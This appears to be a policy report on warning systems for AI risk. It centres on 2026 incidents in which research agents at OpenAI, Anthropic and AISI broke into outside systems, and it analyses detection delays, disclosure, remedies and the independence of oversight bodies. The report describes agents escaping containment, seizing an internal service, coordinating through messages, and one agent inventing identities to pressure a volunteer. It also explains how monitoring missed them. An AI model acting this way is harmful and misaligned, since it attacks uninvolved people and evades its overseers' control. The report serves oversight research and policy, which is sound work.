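Suppose a $10 billion catastrophe happens once a century. Its expected cost is $100 million a year, so an analyst who recognised only a fifth of that cost would leave out $80 million a year. The formula assumes that the underwriters are right on average, but they might not be, because nobody can check their figures against a disaster that has never happened.

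The proposal calls for separate staff to imagine dangers and to judge their probability, with each group working independently. This division differs from the one between warning and estimating. It would answer part of Manosevitz's worry about a warning unit that believes its own alarms, because the unit's members would not decide how likely their scenarios were. A safety institute could do this on a small scale by having one tester write a scenario and two forecasters, who had no part in writing it, judge its probability.

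Carpenter and colleagues also consider whether frightening scenarios could lead underwriters to exaggerate risks. This matters most for a "red line event", their term for an event with such a high expected cost that a regulator would prohibit or delay the use of AI. They think detailed scenarios help to restrain excessive pessimism. In principle such scenarios should, because every extra condition makes a story less likely. If a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is only about 3%. But people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, so underwriters should estimate each step separately before estimating the whole.

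Some dangers will remain in the third category however many scenarios the group writes. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not imagined. An official who sees a total for 200 scenarios should therefore treat it as the risk from those 200, not the whole risk from AI.

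## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were detected and reported

In 2026, AI agents that labs and a safety institute were running for research broke into, or tried to break into, computer systems belonging to people uninvolved in the research. Few testers had clearly foreseen this danger. The known cases did little lasting harm, but they are the best test so far of how quickly anyone notices a dangerous agent and tells the people affected, because four of the disclosures contain enough dates to measure the delays.

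### The dates

Most of the dates below come from the organisations that ran the agents. The Australian dates come mainly from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age compiled into a timeline in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude models break into an outside organisation's systems during hacking tests, the earliest of three such incidents | Nobody at Anthropic |
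| Late May | OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | Nobody at OpenAI or in the government |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity by agents on OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's responders |
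| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI gets another alert, traces it to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its tests and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
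| 25–28 July | Agents in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) target real people and organisations | AISI, on 28 July |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations its models broke into | The two it could reach |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents | The public |
| 4 August | AISI discloses its incident | The public |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach | OpenAI |
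| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody there until the next day |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister announces the breach | The public |

These dates give the following delays:

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Telling them to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 3 days |
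| AISI | Up to 3 days | Up to 7 days for GitHub | Unknown, but 7 days from detection |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | 29 days or more | 14 days |

The Hugging Face row shows how long OpenAI took. Anthropic's range is wide because the company has given only the month of its earliest case, not the day. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by 12 August at the latest. If it found the breach earlier, detection took less than 54 days and OpenAI waited more than 29 days before telling anyone in Australia.

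### Three early signs at OpenAI

Hugging Face's own detection system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion into the company's systems, and the company reported it to law enforcement. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had done the hacking but not which model the agent ran on.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. By OpenAI's account, it did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents. It found out through separate activity, when an alert on 19 July flagged agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models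 were responsible. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might well have taken longer than eight days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites people familiar with the investigation, likewise puts the discovery well after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day that two independent research firms published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to the dates in OpenAI's report, its staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack.

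In late May, a team noticed that an agent was on the internet without permission and that agents were leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call responders linked it to a hacking test and to the agents' messages, and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline that day, fixed the flaws they had found and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet minutes into 8 July.

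The trackers saw signs and acted fast in July, but they treated each sign as a fault to repair. On-call responders found the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it in early July. Someone who had read the May observation and the June record together could have told them, and could have asked what the agents were trying to reach. This is the best evidence from 2026 for having a person or small staff with time to reread old reports.

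Warning signs are easier to recognize in hindsight. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but judging how clear they were at the time would require knowing how many similar alerts its responders cleared in the same weeks without any harm.

Better monitoring might have caught the agents without a human reader. OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its research work. It believes the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, though this is the company's assessment of its own tool. A day's warning would have been enough time to cut off the network.

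### Why Anthropic went looking

Anthropic began its review on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff went through 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the review, found all three incidents by the second day, and told the organisations after the weekend. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

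Nearly all of the delay was therefore in detection. Anthropic explained why in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): it watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something that happens once in about 23,500 runs. If reviewers read a random share *s* of the transcripts, then

> chance of reading at least one of the six runs = 1 − (1 − *s*)^6

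Reviewers who read 1% of the transcripts would have a 6% chance of opening one that contained the evidence, and those who read 10% would have a 47% chance. The 1% and 10% are invented for illustration. The reviewers would also have to recognise the evidence. A warning unit would have done no better, because nobody had opened the transcripts that contained it.

Another organisation's systems caught part of one incident, in which a Claude model put a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic learned of this only from its July review.

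OpenAI's public statement served as a warning, though OpenAI did not write it as one. Other labs learned from it that a particular failure was possible, and one of them checked for it within two days. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much larger search that raised Anthropic's count to four incidents. All four occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built.

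### The safety institute's own incident

AISI noticed its incident soonest. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

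The people running AISI's test understood the alert within minutes and didn't need a separate warning staff, as defenders of ordinary analysts would predict. But AISI admits that it relied on general security monitoring and had no monitoring of the test itself as it ran. It had also deliberately given the agents open internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

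The timing suggests a missed warning. The behaviour started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and one day after Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was among the models that had attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic says it notified its testing partner and the three organisations on 27 July, but does not mention telling others who were testing the same model. A two-line message to AISI on 24 July, asking it to check what its agents could reach, would have taken almost no effort.

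It might not have worked. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access but had it by mistake, so AISI could have decided that the problem did not apply to a test where access was deliberate. Still, no rule required anyone at Anthropic to consider who else faced the same risk.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Medicare breach took the longest to become public after OpenAI found it, and everyone involved contributed to the delay. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, after failing to get data from another government body, the agent broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and took public and non-public files. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, also dates the breach to June. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*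 (2026) gives 18 July, which is probably a mistake for 18 June, the date in America at the time.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs and had recorded it by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff saw the email nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI safety institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

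OpenAI's email was accurate. In it, OpenAI described the flaw, said it had found no sign of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing. But unlike the invented letter about Model K, the email was not addressed to a named official and did not ask for a reply the same day. This notice about a government break-in sat unread in a shared inbox, which shows why Grabo required that the recipient know he has been warned.

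By September the incident was over, but the delay in reporting it still mattered because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 29 days before the government could close it. If Australia had required labs to tell victims within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have gone out by 15 August, at least 26 days sooner.

OpenAI could move faster, since it told Hugging Face within a day. The difference is partly excusable because Hugging Face was already investigating an attack that everyone knew about, whereas the Medicare breach turned up in an enormous search of old records. But on 26 August, two weeks after recording the breach, OpenAI published its plan to clarify who decides on notifying affected parties, and it then took another 15 days to notify Australia.

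The government said no personal information had been taken and that it had closed the portal. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long", and ordered an inquiry that would also examine why Australian agencies had missed the breach. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may have been affected.

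### What the existing monitors contributed

None of the public trackers found these incidents, because the evidence was in private logs. The Loss of Control Observatory's high count for July reflected what users had seen. Trackers recorded the labs' incidents only after the labs announced them.

Estimates did slightly better. The Five Eyes statement came out 19 days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the agencies were right about the speed. But their advice was for companies that might be attacked, so it gave a lab no reason to examine its own tests.

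No alarm came through the formal channels in California or, as far as the public knows, in the EU. Easterly complained in the Oman Observer that incidents without serious harm are easy to dismiss. Most reporting laws exclude such incidents.

OpenAI's internal risk threshold prompted a warning 27 days after the attack began, when it should have done so before any harm. On 7 August the company said that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be its first to reach the "critical" level for hacking, and it paused any internal use that did not meet stricter security rules. The Center for AI Safety describes this as a response to what OpenAI had learned from the attack.

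### IST's Level 2

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rated the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. It did so because the agents' behaviour had moved from tests into real systems, and because all three incidents showed the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. IST also found that in all three, testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

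IST considered AISI's case the most worrying because several indicators appeared together, including deception and manipulation. That combination can qualify as Level 3 if tests with safeguards off count as real use. An official who had agreed to act at Level 3 could not have been sure whether to act.

The rating came with six open questions:

1. Who else was affected?
2. How can labs monitor agents better?
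3. What exactly did the test instructions tell the models?
4. How did the agents collaborate?
5. What should a standard disclosure contain?
6. Have the leading labs crossed a shared threshold of capability?

The Medicare portal was one of the other victims, which the public learned seven weeks later. IST had based its danger rating on the cases that labs had chosen to publish, as any outsider has to. OpenAI's 26 August report answered much of the question about collaboration.

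The question about a shared threshold, which IST asked because all the incidents involved models from two labs, is harder to answer. Meta then found that its models had also broken out of tests and hacked companies, which makes coincidence less likely. But a shared supplier could also explain part of the pattern, since The Next Web had reported over the summer that breaches at three labs involved one vendor. The explanation matters because a jump in capability would call for caution with every new model, whereas a careless supplier would call for alerting its customers. No single lab had enough information to tell which explanation was right, which supports the proposals for a coordinator.

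### The official response

American politicians reacted quickly. A House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and two representatives introduced a bill that would require labs to be able to shut down their models. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

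The EU had more power to compel answers but took longer to use it. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. On 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement, the scientific panel held a special meeting on the incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president. Panel members then contributed to the questions the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Commission, the Office asked about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

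The request for every instance is the most useful part because it puts IST's question about other victims to the companies, which are the only ones who can answer it. They have to reply to a regulator instead of choosing what to publish.

The Commission may have little power to act on the replies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the AI Act covered the incidents, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026)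 quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the answers. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

That was 136 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is not especially slow for an investigation. The wait delayed no warning, because the labs had stopped or restricted the tests in July. But if the research exemption holds, the strongest regulator in the field will have no clear authority over the place where all these incidents began.

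### Which remedy would have saved the most time

The dates allow a rough comparison of what different remedies might have achieved:

| Remedy | Hugging Face | Anthropic's earliest case | AISI | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring every run as it happens | 8 days, and perhaps no attack | 85 to 114 days | Up to 3 days | Up to 54 days |
| A duty to tell victims within 72 hours | None | None | Up to 4 days | 26 days or more |
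| A named contact who must reply | None | Perhaps the organisation Anthropic could not reach | None | Up to 9 days |
| Someone who connects early signs and passes them on | Perhaps no attack | None | Perhaps no incident | None |

Live monitoring would have saved the most time, and the people who run the tests are best placed to do it. In this respect, the incidents support having the people who do the day-to-day tracking also issue urgent warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all reached this conclusion. When an agent tries to leave its test, Anthropic's new system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is building a similar system.

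The events of 27 June showed that somebody still has to act on an alert. OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Advocates of repairing the response want this kind of rule, and it would probably have stopped the run in June, but nobody would have learned from it what to fix. OpenAI had already stopped its hacking tests once, in July, and the agents were on the internet again a day after the tests resumed.

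The Medicare case supports the same position more strongly. OpenAI could have sent an email in August without better analysis or a better warning unit, but it lacked a deadline and a named contact in Canberra. Its 30-minute goal applies only to telling its own staff.

The argument for separate warning staff rests on the bottom row of the table. Before the attack on Hugging Face, and again on the Friday before AISI's incident, someone had the relevant facts but no one was responsible for working out what they meant for others. One person at each lab could do that if they could read every team's incident logs and were free to call people outside the lab.

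## Which tasks suit labs, safety institutes and independent forecasters

A lab employee who is free to call outsiders still needs them to believe the call. The people closest to the evidence about a frontier model work for the company that sells it, while people with nothing to sell see much less of that evidence. Each kind of organisation is weak at something a monitor needs:

| | Labs | Safety institutes | Independent forecasters |
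|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Full, including logs and unreleased models | Whatever labs share before release | Public models and published results |
| Speed | Minutes, once somebody looks | Days or weeks around each test | From continuous (markets) to monthly (panels) |
| Independence | Low | Free of sales targets, but dependent on ministers and on labs' goodwill | Usually higher, though funders and reputations matter |
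| Forecasting record | Mostly private | Little that anyone could score | Public, and too slow on AI progress |
| Power to make others act | Full over their own models, little over anything else | Little of their own, but governments behind them can give orders | None |
| Best suited to | Tracking and tactical warning | Strategic warning | Estimates |

### What a lab can do alone

A lab can read its agents' logs and stop a run immediately, so day-to-day tracking and the most urgent alarms have to start with the lab. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, could have searched its 141,006 test runs. A lab's estimates are less useful to outsiders, who can't check most of the evidence and know that the lab has a stake in the answer.

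Ordinary risk management suggests where to divide the work. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow the stages in international standards, which keep risk *analysis* apart from risk *evaluation*. Analysis establishes how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Evaluation decides whether that risk is acceptable. A lab has to do much of the analysis because it holds the evidence, but it is a poor judge of what is acceptable when other people would bear most of the damage. (The paper leaves communication and reporting out of its review to keep the scope manageable, so it has little to offer on who should send a warning.)

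A lab could appoint an incident officer from outside the teams that build or sell models to read every team's logs. The officer would report to the board and have standing permission to call a named person at the safety institute without first asking the lawyers or the press office. The lab would publish its incident counts on fixed dates, along with the number of runs so that readers could calculate a rate. Fixed dates would make it harder to time bad news around a product launch or share sale.

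### Warnings from companies with something to sell

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning the public that their own models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. The Associated Press asked what they had to gain in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. Both companies needed new capital and were expected to list on the stock market. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

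*Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), Hürriyet Daily News' abridged version of the story, quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook. He thought the calls for caution were meant to win over investors, and that the biggest labs were building "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's answer deals with the timing, since a campaign that began years ago was not started for a share sale, but it doesn't deal with Rolfes's point that regulation might also protect large companies from competition. OpenAI's answer is stronger if the pause was expensive, because a company that only wanted attention could have got it for less money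 by publishing another essay.

An official can allow for a lab's motives with Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real before the lab says anything, *a* the chance that the lab would warn if it were real, and *b* the chance that it would warn if it were not. Then

> chance that the danger is real, given a warning = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose *p*, the chance that the danger is real, is 5%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) One lab benefits from the publicity that general warnings bring, so it would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its warning raises the chance only to about 7%. Another lab would lose money by warning that its own Model K can take over a network and asking for a delay. It would give that warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it weren't, so its warning raises the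 chance to about 57%.

A specific warning that goes against a lab's own interests therefore deserves much more belief than a general one. But the second lab would fail to warn of half the real dangers, so its silence lowers the chance of a real danger only from 5% to 2.6%. An official who relied on such warnings would be right to believe them but would miss many dangers. Officials need outside testers for the cases in which the lab says nothing.

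Some critics reject the alarms altogether. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, dismissed calls for an AI slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. These claims are about who benefits from the alarms. They don't change the evidence, which includes a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

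The journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, also thinks the alarms are inflated, but he is suspicious of both sides. He argues that technologists gain publicity and profit from warning of bioterrorism and machine takeovers, and that calling AI a national security issue keeps the public out of decisions about it. He also sees a conflict of interest in critics such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. These two prominent AI researchers accused the big labs of stoking fear to win favourable regulation, but both advocate openly available models, whose makers would suffer under a licensing system that only large companies could afford.

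Klippenstein prefers the calmer government assessments. He quotes three sentences on AI from the Annual Threat Assessment and notes that none mentions extinction or superintelligence. The Department of Homeland Security described AI as "adding layers of complexity" to existing threats such as fraud and disinformation. RAND, which does much of its research for the Pentagon, compared AI to a source of "entropy and chaos" in problems people already have.

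This usefully corrects the headlines, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The homeland security assessment and the RAND report date from autumn 2024, and the intelligence agencies stopped taking in new information in March 2026, so none of them could cover the summer's break-ins. One of the three sentences also includes the claim that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", which is close to what the alarmed people are asking for. And a general estimate is supposed to concentrate on what is likely, so a calm estimate can be right even when an urgent warning about an unlikely disaster is also right.

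Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as military AI systems already used to kill people. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes a similar argument about the harms of data centres and AI weapons.

Shoker's point holds even if every warning is sincere, because officials and newspapers have limited attention. It is a good argument for keeping tracking separate from warning. The Associated Press listed "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the awkward subjects that talk of unproven threats displaces, and those incidents are the best evidence for some of the threats. A lab that had to publish its incident record on a fixed date could not talk about future risks instead. Nor could a safety institute let one alarming scenario dominate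 a report on current harms.

### What a safety institute can add

Safety institutes are best placed to give strategic warning because they see some models before release and don't profit from them. But they depend on the labs for access. CAISI, the American institute, tests models that labs submit voluntarily, and ABC News describes an administration with little interest in regulating. An institute's testers may therefore hesitate to upset the labs or the president, who controls their budget.

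The governments that run safety institutes can force labs to withdraw models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used an export-control order to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the suspension lasted 18 days. They object that officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion, with no process set out in law. According to the news outlet Rudaw, OpenAI also limited its latest model to approved partners at the government's request.

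That power makes warnings worth sending, but it may also make testers reluctant to send them. A tester who thinks there is a 5% chance of serious harm might hold back if the likely response is to switch off a product worldwide. A lab that fears the same response might submit fewer models. Officials could reduce both problems by publishing in advance how they would respond to each level of evidence, with milder steps for weaker evidence.

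An institute might separate warnings from its other work by appointing one or two warning officers who take no part in negotiating access with labs. They would report directly to an official who can act, such as the National Cyber Director in the Model K example, and not through a department whose job is to promote the AI industry. They would also send a copy of each warning to a partner institute abroad, so that a government that considers the subject a hoax would find it harder to suppress the warning.

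A safety institute would publish test results on a schedule. It would keep each warning private for, say, 90 days, then publish it with the original probability and an account of what happened. Attack details could stay secret. Institutes mostly lack a forecasting record that outsiders can check, and publishing the warnings would build one over time.

### What forecasters can add

Independent forecasters are the natural choice for writing estimates because their scores are public and they don't need a lab's permission to publish. But they work mostly from public evidence, and they have underestimated how fast AI would improve, as with the mathematics medal it won in 2025.

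Some forecasters also write scenarios, which readers can mistake for estimates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive and escape control. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus praised its vividness but called it "dead on arrival" as a scientific analysis because it did not seriously analyse alternatives. That criticism is fair if a reader wants to know how likely the story is, but it matters less if the purpose is to get people to imagine something they haven't considered, which is part of warning.

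A forecasting group could separate these jobs by having some people write scenarios and others judge their probability, as Carpenter and colleagues suggested with insurers. The group would publish every forecast, including any that prove wrong, and let others decide how to respond. When a safety institute has a worrying result, it could show a few forecasters the log in confidence and ask for a probability within two days. The forecasters would get better evidence, and the institute would get a second opinion from people who don't need access to the lab's next model.

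Forecasters should not have to decide when their own numbers justify an alarm. An official who would act on a 3% probability can say so beforehand, and the forecasting platform can notify them when the forecast reaches it. The official would still need to check why the forecast moved, since one trader can shift the price in a market with few traders.

### Conflicts of interest on expert panels

Judgements made outside the labs aren't necessarily independent, because labs and their investors also fund outside research. The EU and the UN have each set up a scientific panel on AI, with very different protections for their independence.

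The European Commission bars experts from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, from the time they apply until the end of their two-year term. A researcher could apparently leave a lab just before applying and return the month after the term ends. Members must also declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and keep the declaration up to date. A secretariat publishes the declarations and manages conflicts of interest, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

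Shrishak and Ryan, in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, written for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, doubted that anyone could manage such conflicts. AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks, so an expert with no contract with a lab might still owe their career to industry funding. They also argued for strictness because a company could overturn the EU's decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. They seem right about the danger but too pessimistic about the remedy. Excluding everyone whose university has ever taken industry money would leave few people who understand frontier models, and a member with a close tie can instead sit out a particular vote.

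Strict independence also limits access to labs' information. Shrishak's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* asked for references to trade secrets to be removed from the draft rules because members were already bound to secrecy. The final regulation still requires the AI Office to consider trade secrets when a member asks for a lab's information. Europe has therefore kept lab employees off the panel without giving members a reliable way to get the information those employees have.

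The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's panel in February 2026. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government, but the UN chose a looser rule. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that governments readily agreed to keep industry at a distance from the panel but argued over how far to distance themselves.

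Funding is another worry. In July Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and that its documents contained no declarations of members' interests. They said this was not evidence of capture. They also noted that the panel drew heavily on developers' tests of their own systems, despite warning against relying on them. One of Tucker's colleagues, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

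On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) made a sharper accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleging that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed also reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. In its *FAQ*, which predates the accusation, the UN defends the panel in general terms, saying that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the UN does not review or approve their findings.

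Experts disclose their interests to the UN, but readers also need to see those declarations to decide whether to trust a warning. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC standing committee reviews its own experts' declarations in confidence. In addition to publication, Tucker and colleagues recommend a committee that can exclude members from particular discussions, pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular report, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that supports them.

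The alleged ties don't show that the panel's findings are wrong. Its brief on the Hugging Face attack, published four days before Ahmed's article, was unfavorable to OpenAI, since its first lesson was that basic security practices had been overlooked. Funders and members could also influence which dangers a panel studies without changing what it says about any company. Tucker's group thought the emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrored the research of some prominent members, and wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics.

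### Three ways to divide the work

Governments could give all three functions to one body, set up a warning unit inside a safety institute, or let a different organisation handle each function.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body with three products | The people who know the evidence write everything | The agreed view softens the warning | Separate approval for warnings; published dissent |
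| A warning unit inside a safety institute | Somebody has time to look for danger | The unit loses touch with the testers, or warns too often | Daily access to testers; attached objections; scored probabilities |
| A network of bodies | No single interest controls all three functions | Evidence gets stuck, or one source looks like several | A coordinator with deadlines; a stated origin for all evidence |

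The UN panel's September brief shows how one body can keep different judgements separate. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the brief separates what the attack showed from what might happen with more capable agents, so readers can accept its account of the attack even if they doubt what it says about future agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat that uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable.

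The brief is still not a warning in the sense used here. The UN calls the panel an "early-warning system", but its mandate rules out prescribing policy, so it can't tell a named official what to do by a set deadline. The panel published the brief 62 days after OpenAI's announcement, which was quick for a group of 40 people but far too slow for responding to an agent loose on a network. The panel's first report also shows how a single body can obscure disagreement. It presented a broad consensus and noted that "no member endorses every point", without saying who disagreed about what. A body with three products could let any two members send a warning under their own names, which would stop the majority from weakening it.

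A unit inside a safety institute avoids some of that pressure, but it risks becoming a small office that nobody consults. Its staff need to work alongside the testers and report to an official who has agreed to read what they send. A month without warnings also needs to count as a good result, because staff who have to justify their budget with warnings will issue them even when they aren't warranted.

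A network of labs, safety institutes and independent forecasters roughly exists now, but without the connections between them. Its main attraction is credibility, because an official can compare a lab's claim with an institute's test and a forecaster's probability. But agreement among them may mean little. If the institute relies on the lab's log, the forecasters on the institute's summary and a scientific panel on both, the official will mistake one piece of evidence for four, much as readers of the daily briefs on Iraq mistook repetition for corroboration. Each organisation should therefore state which evidence it gathered itself.

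Handovers also take time. Suppose the institute that tested Model K on 9 March spends three days getting a probability from forecasters, then passes everything to a coordinator, who takes another three days. The National Cyber Director gets the letter on 15 March, one day before hospitals have to start work. A single body could have sent it on the evening of the test. A warning unit could have sent it the next morning, after giving the testers a few hours to object.

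A coordinating office of the kind proposed for dangerous capabilities, or Easterly's weekly council, could coordinate the network if someone worked there between meetings. Even then, the institute should raise an alarm without waiting for the others. It could send the director its own letter on 9 March, marked as one team's judgement, and the forecasters could send their figure on the 12th. The director could tell hospitals to start their repairs straight away, then wait for the forecasters' figure before making the more expensive decision of whether to ask the lab for a delay.
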